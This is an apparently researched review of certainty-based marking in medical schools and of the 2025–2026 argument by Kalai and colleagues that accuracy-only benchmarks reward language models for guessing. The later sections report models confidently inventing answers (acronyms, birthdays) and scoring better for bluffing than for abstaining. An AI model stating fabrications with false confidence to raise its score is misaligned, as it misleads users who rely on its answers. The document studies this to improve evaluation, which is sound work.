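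A more basic objection is that an examination should record whether students know the right answer, not how sure they are of it. Gardner-Medwin replies that a lucky guess is not knowledge, and that a firm misconception is much worse than admitted ignorance. Most teachers would probably agree with the first point, but the second depends on what the marks are for. A student who confidently names the wrong drug may be more dangerous than one who has no idea, but a university ranking students on their knowledge of pharmacology could reasonably give both zero.

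Gardner-Medwin and Curtin themselves raise two further problems. CBM makes reusing published questions more harmful, because a student who has seen the answer before can safely claim level 3. Students were also overconfident on questions with several options. Lack of practice may explain this, but they also suggest that a student who is rightly sure that three of five options are wrong may wrongly carry that confidence over to her choice between the last two.

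### After the examinations

UCL began using CBM in summative medical examinations in 2001 and was still doing so in 2006, according to Gardner-Medwin. It is unclear when or why this ended. His 2006 and 2013 analyses both cover 17 examinations, which fits the practice ending soon after 2006, but he may also have reused old data. In the 2013 analysis, he describes CBM as a working system for self-tests and gives no date or reason for any change in the examinations. The UCL case therefore shouldn't be treated as evidence that the method failed or that it lasted.

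Few other universities adopted CBM. By 2006, students at more than 30 British universities had opened the exercises from campus computers, but Gardner-Medwin and Curtin found that staff outside UCL were slow to take up the method, despite enthusiasm at conferences. This was partly because the main online teaching platforms did not support it in 2007.

That obstacle has largely gone. Moodle, a widely used platform for online courses, now includes the London scheme. Moodle's *Using certainty-based marking* explains that the marks and thresholds are the same. A teacher can apply the scheme to an ordinary quiz without rewriting the questions.

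## Trials of certainty-based marking at other medical schools

Gardner-Medwin's results at UCL came from students who had practised certainty-based marking and mostly answered true/false questions. The mark scheme made each certainty level the best choice over some range of confidence. Other medical schools have tried the method with students new to it, other types of question and different mark schemes, so the UCL results may not hold there.

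### A new scoring matrix in Tehran

In autumn 2021, second-year medical students in Tehran took ten epidemiology examinations with four options per question. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, marked the same answers by both methods. They analysed 935 results, but some students may have contributed several, since all the students came from one year group. The results did not affect anyone's progress through the course.

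| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark | If 40% sure | If 60% sure | If 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 0 | p | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | 2 | -1 | 3p - 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| High | 3 | -2 | 5p - 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

All three expected marks are equal when p is 50%. Below 50% the low level has the highest expected mark, and above 50% the high level does, so the moderate level is never the best choice. A student who is 60% sure gains by claiming high certainty. The rule is not a proper scoring rule for three levels of certainty, because it only separates answers above 50% from those below.

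In Tehran, each step up in certainty level raised the penalty for a wrong answer by the same amount, whereas in London the second step raised it by more than the first. This created a range of certainty in which the middle level was the best choice. Rashidi and colleagues worried that such heavy penalties would make students avoid the highest level. They may be right, but if the rewards rise in equal steps, the penalty has to rise more at the second step than at the first for the middle level to be useful.

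### Who moved across the pass line

The Tehran researchers converted the CBM totals to the university's scale of 0 to 20, on which 10 is a pass.

| | Number-right scoring | CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.09 | 12.27 |
| Passed | 794 (84.9%) | 743 (79.5%) |
| Scored 17 or more | 8.4% | 4.7% |

Average scores were significantly lower under CBM in nine of the ten examinations. Rashidi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CBM produced higher average scores and pass rates, which contradicts their results.

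The conversion probably explains much of the fall. Most of the published scores fit a conversion that sets the worst possible total at 0 and the best at 20. On that scale, a high-certainty answer is worth a full question if right and nothing if wrong, as under number-right scoring. A low-certainty answer is worth 0.6 of a question if right and 0.4 if wrong. Choosing lower certainty levels therefore moves scores towards 10, and most students were already above 10. A student who guessed blindly at every question and chose low certainty each time could expect 9 out of 20, compared with 5 under number-right scoring.

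Of the 794 students who passed under number-right scoring, 85 failed under CBM, while 34 of the 141 who failed under number-right scoring passed under CBM. The next table shows how this can happen, using two students who each answer 20 questions.

| | High certainty | Low certainty | Number-right score | CBM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 3 right, 5 wrong | 8 right, 4 wrong | 11 | 9.4 |
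| Second student | 5 right, 3 wrong | 4 right, 8 wrong | 9 | 10.6 |

The first student fails because most of her confident answers are wrong. If students answer every question, one who gets more right than wrong can fail under this conversion only if she is more confident, on average, in her wrong answers than in her right ones. The 85 students who dropped below the pass mark probably misjudged their answers in this way.

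Rashidi and colleagues suggest that CBM failed students who had guessed and passed better-qualified ones. They acknowledge that they had no separate measure of competence to test this. The examinations were also short, with about 11 to 25 questions judging by the scores, so one or two answers could decide a result. One examination accounted for 14 of the 34 students who moved up to a pass. In the other nine, 84 students moved down and 20 moved up.

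### How often confident answers are wrong

A larger trial at Paris Diderot University used a rule under which the middle confidence level is sometimes the best choice. Tabibzadeh, Mullaert and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge self-monitoring, efficiency, and determinants of self-confidence statement in multiple choice questions*, studied 842 second- and third-year students who took 12 tests. On a question with one right answer, an answer marked "very confident" scored 1.2 if right and -0.3 if wrong. One marked "moderately confident" scored 1 or 0, and one marked "not confident" scored 0.8 or 0.2. If p is the probability of being right, the expected marks are 1.5p - 0.3, p and 0.6p + 0.2, so the middle level is best when p is between 50% and 60%. Most of the questions could have several right answers and gave partial credit, so these thresholds apply only to the minority with one.

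Students chose the highest certainty level for 52% of all questions. This 52% consisted of 33% answered completely correctly, 4% answered completely wrong, and the rest answered with some mistakes. About one in 13 answers at this level was therefore completely wrong. But exaggerating certainty was unusually safe in this trial, because students received the higher of their adjusted and ordinary test scores.

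At the University of Otago in New Zealand, high certainty meant that a student would not need to consult a colleague or a reference before answering. In *Defining and tracking medical student self-monitoring using multiple-choice question item certainty*, Tweed, Purdie and Wilkinson (2020) followed 737 students through four progress tests over two years. The students were right on 84.2% of their high-certainty answers, close to the 83% at the top certainty level in the first London self-tests.

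Tabibzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research in which confident wrong answers were more likely to lead to harmful decisions. They also warn that strong students may be more dangerous when they are wrong. In Paris, the top fifth of students were very confident in 36% of their completely wrong answers, compared with 24% for the bottom fifth, though this difference was not quite statistically significant.

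But strong students made fewer errors. Of their very confident answers, 3% were completely wrong, compared with 17% for the bottom fifth. This rate matters to patients, who need to know how often a doctor who sounds certain is wrong.

### Whether practice improves calibration

After every test, the Otago students saw how often they had been right at each certainty level. If such feedback improves calibration, the effect might show over two years. The table compares each group's 2015 results with its results a year later.

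| Year of course | Right overall | Right at high certainty | Right at "no certainty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, then 3 | 37.5%, then 42.2% | 78.7%, then 82.0% | 27.0%, then 28.4% |
| 3, then 4 | 46.2%, then 51.8% | 81.2%, then 83.6% | 33.4%, then 39.1% |
| 4, then 5 | 55.5%, then 61.1% | 86.1%, then 88.0% | 37.1%, then 40.1% |

Both the high-certainty answers and those that students described as effectively guesses became more reliable. Growing knowledge could explain both changes without any improvement in judgement. The "guesses" were also much better than chance, since the questions had 5 to 16 options. Students seem to have had partial knowledge that they did not recognise, although they took the tests in their own time, not under examination conditions.

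Tweed and colleagues counted a student's self-monitoring as adequate if her answers were right more often as her certainty rose and her high-certainty answers were not significantly less accurate than those of the students as a whole. Over the four tests, 7.2% of students improved on this measure and 5.6% declined, a difference that chance could easily explain. The measure would miss many real improvements, because 70.8% of students met both conditions every time and it compares students with one another. The students also gained no marks for judging their certainty well.

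Other evidence is mixed. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* reports that Kämmer and colleagues followed medical students for ten semesters and found that their knowledge grew, but their ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones did not. In Paris, third-year students matched confidence to correctness more often than second-years, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* reports that students predicted their own grades more accurately by the fourth examination than at the first. That study had only about 30 students, and predicting a grade is a different skill from judging a single answer.

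Occasionally stating one's certainty, or spending more years at medical school, does not reliably improve calibration. Frequent practice with marks at stake may improve it more, but a proper test would need a comparison group that studied the same material without this practice.

### Whether students accept the scheme

*Use of certainty-based marking in a second-year medical student cohort* (Schoendorfer and Emmett, 2012) describes a pilot at the University of Queensland that offered 400 students ten optional practice questions a week for four weeks. The pilot used CBM in weeks 1, 2 and 4 and ordinary questions in week 3. The researchers wanted to learn what students thought of CBM, so the pilot is not evidence about calibration (how well students judged their answers).

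Only 15% of the students used the questions in the first week and 8% in the last. In the previous module, between 40% and 46% had used ordinary practice questions each week. Schoendorfer and Emmett concluded that students were less willing to take part in CBM. But use was also low in week 3, at 9%, when the questions had no certainty levels. The first two weeks may have discouraged students, or students may have had less time or interest during that module.

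Of those who gave an opinion, 57% found CBM useful, 67% said it took more time, and 86% thought it better suited to revision than to examinations.

Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj found a similar preference in Ljubljana, where 89 fifth-year students took a 20-question revision test under the London rule. *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (2022) reports that 94% found CBM useful and 78% found it fair, but that students wanted more practice before it counted towards grades. These percentages exclude the 40 participants who did not complete the questionnaires.

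The most enthusiastic responses came from an Iranian study of 117 volunteers in the *Journal of Medical Education*. Ghadermarzi and colleagues gave them 100 clinical questions, most with five options, and 81% wanted future examinations to use the new marking. The three certainty levels earned a third, two-thirds or all of a mark for a right answer. The listed penalties for a wrong answer were 0, 0.33 and 1.33, which make the middle level the best choice above about 50% certainty and the top level the best above about 75%. But the description could also mean that the examiners divided these penalties by one less than the number of options. With five options, that would lower the thresholds to about 20% and 43%, so even a blind guesser would have no reason to choose the lowest level.

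The volunteers answered 99% of the questions and said they would have answered 94% in an ordinary examination with penalties. Ghadermarzi and colleagues took this as a sign of better validity, but fewer blanks do not show that a score measures knowledge better. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of students was also not significantly wider under the new rule.

Opinion was more divided in larger and less selective groups. In Tehran, 49% of survey respondents thought CBM fair, and 67% wanted no penalty even for a confident error. At Nijmegen in the Netherlands, where Hendriks and colleagues found no effect on examination scores, 43% of respondents wanted more CBM and 33% did not. Students who made a confident error saw a message telling them to speak to an instructor, but the number of conversations did not rise. The 389 participants had used CBM in only one of 13 practice modules, usually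 in pairs, so the trial shows little about the effects of regular use.

### The version built into Moodle

The Ljubljana researchers used Moodle, which is free. It shows the average CBM mark, the percentage of right answers (accuracy) and a final score that includes Gardner-Medwin's bonus. In Moodle's example, a student with 80% accuracy and a bonus of 3 percentage points gets a final score of 83%.

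This score suits an existing pass mark better than the Tehran conversion does. A student who guesses blindly at four-option questions and reports low certainty can expect no bonus and a score of 25%, the same as under number-right scoring. In Ljubljana, average accuracy was 79.8%, and the bonus raised the average score to 80.4%. Only 60% of the students had a positive bonus, and the average gain of 0.6 points was well below the 2 to 5 points typical at UCL. Lack of practice could explain the difference, since only one Ljubljana student had known about CBM before, but the UCL examinations also differed in using true/false questions.

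Moodle also shows students how often they were right at each certainty level and warns them if they tend to be overconfident or underconfident. Fifteen of the Ljubljana students said this feedback helped them find gaps in their knowledge.

The set-up can still cause problems for teachers. Moodle's gradebook uses the raw CBM marks rather than the score with the bonus. A perfect paper can therefore reach 300%, and unless an administrator allows grades above 100%, most students may appear to have scored exactly 100%. Staff also need an extra plugin to see the certainty results. The method suits only questions with a single answer, because a student may be sure of one part of a longer response and unsure of another.

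### Why most schools still count right answers

Number-right scoring remains the usual method for multiple-choice tests in medical education, according to Rashidi and colleagues. Smrkolj and colleagues say that only a small number of faculties use CBM. A 2026 simulation study, *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods*, leaves out CBM and compares the three scoring methods it describes as most common in the literature: number-right scoring, formula scoring and subtracting a full mark for each error.

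Gaps in the evidence now explain this better than a lack of software does. Teachers can use Moodle or build their own tools. *Certainty-based marking in multiple-choice assessments in physiology*, for example, describes a test developed with an AI assistant. The trials in Tehran, Queensland and Ljubljana did not repeat Gardner-Medwin's most useful test, which was whether CBM scores on half of an examination predict the number of right answers on the other half better than ordinary scores do. In most of the trials, students' certainty did not affect their marks, so the trials offer little guidance on using CBM in an examination that someone could fail.

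On present evidence, a school can reasonably use CBM for revision, since students can ignore the score and still learn from their confident errors. If CBM is used to decide who passes, students need to practise with it beforehand, the marking rule must give every certainty level a purpose, and the pass mark must be set for the new scores. After its trial, Paris Diderot went further than the other schools and decided to count only the adjusted scores in students' annual results. Students there can now lose marks by exaggerating their confidence, so their results since the change would be better evidence of how CBM works in real examinations.

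## The 2025 argument that accuracy scoring rewards language models for guessing

Developers usually compare language models by number-right scoring. They give each model a *benchmark*, a fixed set of questions or tasks, and publish the percentage it gets right. Under this *binary grading*, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. In September 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argued that such scoring helps explain why language models state falsehoods with confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on four models.

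Researchers call the plausible falsehoods that language models produce *hallucinations*. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the answers expressed uncertainty. In an earlier test, the team asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

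Some of a language model's false statements originate before any grading, in *pretraining*, when the model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. They show that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training is supposed to remove such errors, and the argument about marking concerns why it has not fully done so.

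### Why "I don't know" never pays

Binary grading sets the penalty L at zero, so the answer threshold is also zero. Kalai and colleagues state this as a formal result. Suppose a model has a list of possible answers, one of which is right. Whatever its beliefs, it must assign at least one answer some probability of being right, and the expected mark for giving that answer equals that probability. Abstaining earns nothing, so it is never the best choice.

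The incentive to guess is much stronger when a model has partial knowledge. A model that picks a random date for each of 1,000 unknown birthdays can expect about three right answers and 997 wrong ones, which raises its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points over abstaining. If a model could get 20% of its doubtful questions right, it would gain 200 marks by answering 1,000 of them instead of abstaining.

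Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. For the first two rows of the table, the models received no instructions about scoring. For the last two, the researchers told them that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
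| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini would score higher if each error lost more than about a twelfth of a mark. With the old SAT's deduction of a quarter of a mark, GPT-5-mini would score 10.8% and o4-mini 1.4%. Kalai and colleagues introduced the argument to a wider public in an OpenAI blog post in September 2025, which gave somewhat different figures from an earlier run but showed the same pattern.

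The last row also shows how many marks GPT-5-mini lost by abstaining. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by 61.7 percentage points, and the share it got right rose by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about as accurate as before, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined. Researchers used the same method on human candidates by asking them to answer the questions they had left blank. The abstentions look sensible if a wrong answer loses more than about a tenth of a mark, but under binary grading they lowered the model's score by more than a quarter.

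### Ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards, which are public rankings of language models, to see how common binary grading is. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks and have three in common. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, rank models on their own questions. The four leaderboards use ten different benchmarks in total.

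| Benchmark | Material | Basis of the score | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level questions | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many subjects | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Writing to detailed instructions | Instructions followed | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the correct answer | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real users | Rating from 1 to 10 | Partial |
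| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the correct answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems | Whether the repair passes tests | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions from dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the correct answer | None |

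WildBench, the exception, may also favour guessing. It uses another language model to rate each response, with instructions to give 3 or 4 points to a response that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some problems, which may include hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score less than a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long, wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

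Humanity's Last Exam measures calibration separately, but Kalai and colleagues do not think this solves the problem. A model that got every question wrong and always reported 0% confidence would have perfect calibration. Certainty-based marking avoids this weakness because it gives marks for being right as well as for judging one's certainty. The objection therefore applies only to measuring calibration alone, and a proper scoring rule would answer it.

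The survey is convincing about how these benchmarks award marks, but the researchers chose a small sample of influential benchmarks and used leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, including one on social bias in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that people pay attention to the short summary lists. They point out that Google and OpenAI reported results on many of the same benchmarks when they released models, and that Stanford's 2025 AI Index included six of the ten. The index also noted that benchmarks designed to measure hallucination "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community".

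Kalai and colleagues do not want another hallucination test, because a developer who makes a model more cautious may improve its result on that test but lower its accuracy on many better-known ones. Accuracy can become the main measure even when a benchmark's designers did not intend it to. They give SimpleQA as an example, citing Google's announcement of its Gemini 3 model.

Better models will not remove the incentive to guess either. A model that can search the web can answer more questions, but some answers cannot be found, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Guessing remains the better choice on questions the model cannot answer, as long as a wrong guess loses no marks.

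### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each existing benchmark question. The sentence would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because an error loses t/(1-t) marks, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The Nature version corrects the preprint's mistaken penalty for a threshold of 75%. By then the team had named the method an *open rubric*, meaning that the question states how the examiner will score errors and abstentions, which a closed rubric leaves out.

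Researchers studying hallucination had already used penalties for errors, and a 1970 engineering paper had analysed the trade-off between errors and refusals. But earlier researchers had mostly applied the penalty after the model had answered, without stating it in the instructions. The model was then like a student who knows that errors lose marks but not how many. By choosing an unstated penalty, the benchmark's designer in effect decides which fixed level of caution scores best.

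Suppose four models have the same best answer to each of 100 questions, with well-calibrated confidence of 95% in 40 answers, 70% in 30 and 20% in the other 30. The models differ only in which questions they answer and which they skip.

| When the model answers | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | -250 |
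| Above 50% confidence | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | -40 |
| Above 90% confidence | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| Above the stated threshold | Varies | Varies | 65 | 48 | 20 |

Each of the first three models gets the best score under one penalty but not under the others. The fourth matches the best score under all of them, but only if the question states the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this ability *behavioural calibration*. Examiners can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

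Stating the rule also avoids an argument about the right penalty. The harm from an error varies widely, and Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym with a false figure for how many people a lift can carry. Developers are unlikely to agree on one penalty for all uses, but they can agree on whether a model followed a stated rule. The penalty can then be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, without making the test unfair.

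An examiner can still measure plain accuracy under this scheme by setting the penalty to zero and telling the model to make its best guess. In the SimpleQA figures above, this instruction moved GPT-5-mini from 4.6 points behind o4-mini to 1.6 points ahead. A developer could therefore release a model that usually abstains when unsure and still have it rank as high on accuracy.

### The experiment in Nature

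In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would make caution more attractive to developers. They applied a simple method of reducing hallucinations to four leading models, all since superseded, on SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained.

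The researchers scored the models with and without this check. In one condition, the questions did not mention scoring. In the other, each question stated the credit for abstaining, which was equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 for errors. The table shows average marks per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Penalty 1, scoring not mentioned | Accuracy, told to guess | Penalty 1, scoring stated |
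|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, then 0.61 | 0.43, then 0.52 | 0.71, then 0.73 | 0.46, then 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, then 0.42 | 0.05, then 0.28 | 0.50, then 0.51 | 0.18, then 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, then 0.36 | 0.02, then 0.21 | 0.49, then 0.51 | 0.22, then 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, then 0.34 | 0.07, then 0.14 | 0.46, then 0.47 | 0.14, then 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, shown in the first column of scores, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Yet it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. Judging by the scores, Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28% of the questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%, and GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%. Depending on the model, only about a fifth to a third of the removed answers would have been right.

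Once the questions included the scoring rule, the check raised all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while ordinary accuracy scoring discourages them.

That conclusion combines two different procedures. Abstaining has no benefit when there is no penalty, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that asked the model to choose the better of its two answers. Doing so would probably raise accuracy whether or not the question mentioned scoring. The small gains in the "told to guess" column therefore show that a developer can use a second answer differently depending on whether errors matter. They do not show that the method for reducing hallucinations stops lowering accuracy.

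The second column of scores also casts doubt on how much stating the rule adds. With a penalty of 1, the check helped all four models even when the questions contained no information about scoring, so a penalty alone is enough to make the check worthwhile. Three of the models gained more from the check in this case than under the open rubric.

Comparing the same model with and without the rule stated gives better evidence for open rubrics. With a penalty of 1 and no consistency check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini's and Claude's scores rose by less. The models could therefore use the information to some extent. They also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception.

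The four models abstained far too rarely at the higher thresholds. Without the check, all of them scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by answering nothing. Fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were therefore right with a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% with a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. That is the most likely explanation, but a model could produce the same result if it judged its confidence well and failed to act on the instruction. Human candidates make both mistakes too. Asking the models for their confidence on the same questions would help show which mistake they were making.

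The researchers used default settings and did not adjust for differences in cost, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four companies' models. It also covers only short factual questions. The experiment did not include SWE-bench or a mathematics benchmark, so the case for changing those rests on the general argument.

### How close are the human precedents?

The national examinations that Kalai and colleagues cite as precedents show that millions of candidates can work under a stated penalty for wrong answers. But the penalties were far smaller than most of those proposed for language models, and they served a different purpose.

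| Marking rule | Penalty for an error | Answer threshold | Success rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT before 2016, five options | 1/4 | 20% | 20% |
| Usual rule in NEET and JEE Main, four options | 1/4 | 20% | 25% |
| Formula scoring, true/false | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Open rubrics on SimpleQA | 1, 3 or 9 | 50%, 75% or 90% | Close to 0% |

Formula scoring cancels the average gain from blind guessing, but that gain is almost zero on a question without answer options. A question asking for a birthday has 365 possible answers, so the usual correction would deduct 1/364 of a mark for an error. The reasoning behind the SAT's deduction would therefore leave SimpleQA scores almost unchanged.

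Lord's argument that penalties reduce the effect of luck also applies only weakly to language models. If a model guesses at 2,000 SimpleQA questions with a 5% chance of success on each, luck gives its total a standard deviation of about ten answers, or 0.2 percentage points of the whole test. That matters far less than the 2.2 marks that a student might gain or lose by luck on 20 questions.

Only the other aim of negative marking, to reward people for recognising what they do not know, can justify large penalties. The Dutch progress tests also had this aim, but their penalties on questions with several options were too small to encourage much caution.

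Certainty-based marking is a closer precedent. The thresholds in Gardner-Medwin's London scheme, 67% and 80%, fall within the 50% to 90% range that Kalai and colleagues propose. The scheme also rewards candidates for adjusting to several thresholds instead of one. Kalai and colleagues do not cite the scheme in the Nature article.

An examiner using open rubrics asks a model the same question at several confidence thresholds and sees at which one it stops answering. If the model answers at 50% and 75% but abstains at 90%, its confidence is probably between 75% and 90%. An examiner using the London scheme gets similar information from a single answer and its certainty level, without asking the student to withhold a guess.

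The main objection to negative marking in human examinations is that it is unfair to cautious candidates. This objection is weaker for language models, because developers can change how readily a model answers and users have good reason to want that behaviour tested. The statistical side of the objection remains, because a single penalised score still mixes knowledge with caution. Reporting results at several penalties helps to separate the two. On SimpleQA, the zero-penalty results show that GPT-5-mini and o4-mini have about the same amount of knowledge, and the results without instructions show how differently they behave when their answers are uncertain.

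### Do leaderboards cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in practice optimise benchmark scores when they choose data, designs and training methods. If so, a scoring rule that favours guessing will lead to models that guess, even if nobody wants that. Their survey and experiment support the claim that accuracy scoring rewards guessing. The researchers did not train models under different scoring rules or study how companies decide which model to release.

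In the blog post, Kalai and colleagues wrote that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. A figure in their preprint suggests that later training can harm calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a stage in which developers reward a model for preferred responses, and less so afterwards. The comparison cannot show whether benchmark scores contributed to the change.

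OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained on most SimpleQA questions and had lower accuracy than the older o4-mini. The company's published guidelines for its models already ranked a wrong answer below no answer. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that leaderboards prevent developers from choosing more cautious models. Leaderboards may still have made that choice less attractive, which is all that a claim about incentives requires, but the size of any effect is unknown.

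Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, accept that binary grading encourages fabrication but treat it as only one of four sources of hallucination, alongside gaps and errors in the training data, a trade-off between creativity and accuracy, and the limits of computation. They argue that those limits make hallucination mathematically inevitable. In one proof, they take any list of models that a computer could generate and construct a set of correct answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question.

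Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. They describe a simple system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It could answer few questions, but it would never make up an answer.

Much of this disagreement concerns what counts as a hallucination. In the proof by Mohsin and colleagues, any output that differs from the correct answer counts, so "I don't know" would count too. In another proof, about whether a computer program will ever stop running, the model can answer only yes or no. These proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also believe, but not that a model must state a falsehood when it could abstain. Better marking could therefore reduce false answers without making models know more.

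### Objections to the remedy

People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties but keep guessing otherwise. It would then score well on open rubrics while its users saw no improvement. The Nature experiment did not test for this.

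Open rubrics remove a disadvantage of being cautious by default, since a model like GPT-5-mini can abstain in ordinary conversation and still guess when an accuracy benchmark's instructions call for it. Companies that build products on a model could also state a threshold in its standing instructions, so that users would not have to. But open rubrics do not reward default caution, and a developer who prefers a model that always answers could still build one. To reward such caution, benchmarks would need to include some questions with no stated rule and a penalty suited to the situation. Kalai and colleagues see a use for such tests, but note that the harm of different errors is difficult to judge.

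Another weakness is that the scheme covers only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A person unsure of a date might say "sometime in autumn", offer a guess labelled as one, or ask which person the question means. All of these can be more useful than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues call these three categories "a false trichotomy", but think they are better than a false choice between right and wrong. Elimination marking and probability answers dealt with a similar problem in examinations but gave students extra work. That extra work is not a concern for language models, so the difficulty is mostly in grading free text consistently.

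Frequent abstention might also drive users to a chatbot that always answers, even if many of its answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and the scores in Nature imply that the consistency check made Gemini abstain on about 30% and Grok on about 49%. The check also requires two answers and a judgement for every question, which makes it slower and more expensive than answering once.

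These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday use. SimpleQA includes a question about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna, a Mexican politician, was vice-president, and most people ask chatbots about more familiar matters. Kalai and colleagues tested models, not users, so it is still unclear how many refusals users would tolerate. That number is also likely to vary with the question. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may prefer a poor guess to no answer, but someone checking the load limit of a lift should not get a poor guess.

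In many cases, a chatbot could compromise by giving its best guess and saying that it is unsure, as a student does in the London scheme by choosing the lowest certainty level. Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore such warnings, so withholding the answer may be safer when an error could cause serious harm.

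## Language models marked and trained with penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues used large penalties on questions without answer options. In *Check The Scoreboard*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) instead applied marking rules that examiners had developed for students. They tested 31 language models on 1,000 questions from each of three multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 college subjects) and SuperGPQA (285 graduate subjects). The rules included formula scoring, elimination marking, the London certainty levels, probability answers and *answer until correct*, in which the candidate tries again after each wrong answer. With four options, this last rule gives 1, 2/3, 1/3 or 0 marks for reaching the correct answer on the first, second, third or fourth try.

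Test anxiety has limited the use of penalties for wrong answers in students' exams. Balepur and colleagues point out that language models do not suffer from it, so developers can try marking rules that schools found too stressful.

### Rankings under different rules

The researchers compared the models' ranking under each rule with their ranking by plain accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Small changes in wording can also change the ranking, so the researchers repeated ordinary marking with reworded instructions and other superficial changes. The table gives the results for ARC.

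| Change from ordinary marking | Rank correlation with plain accuracy |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options in a different order | 0.96 |
| Certainty-based marking | 0.95 |
| Formula scoring | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Probability answers | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination marking | 0.80 |

Formula scoring and certainty-based marking changed the ranking of the models no more than rewording the instructions did. This is expected for formula scoring, because most models rarely abstained on ARC, and the deduction cannot change the ranking of candidates who answer every question.

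Elimination marking changed the models' ranking most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tied for first by accuracy but ranked 18th by elimination marking. Balepur and colleagues conclude that elimination marking, probability answers and answer-until-correct marking measure abilities that accuracy does not.

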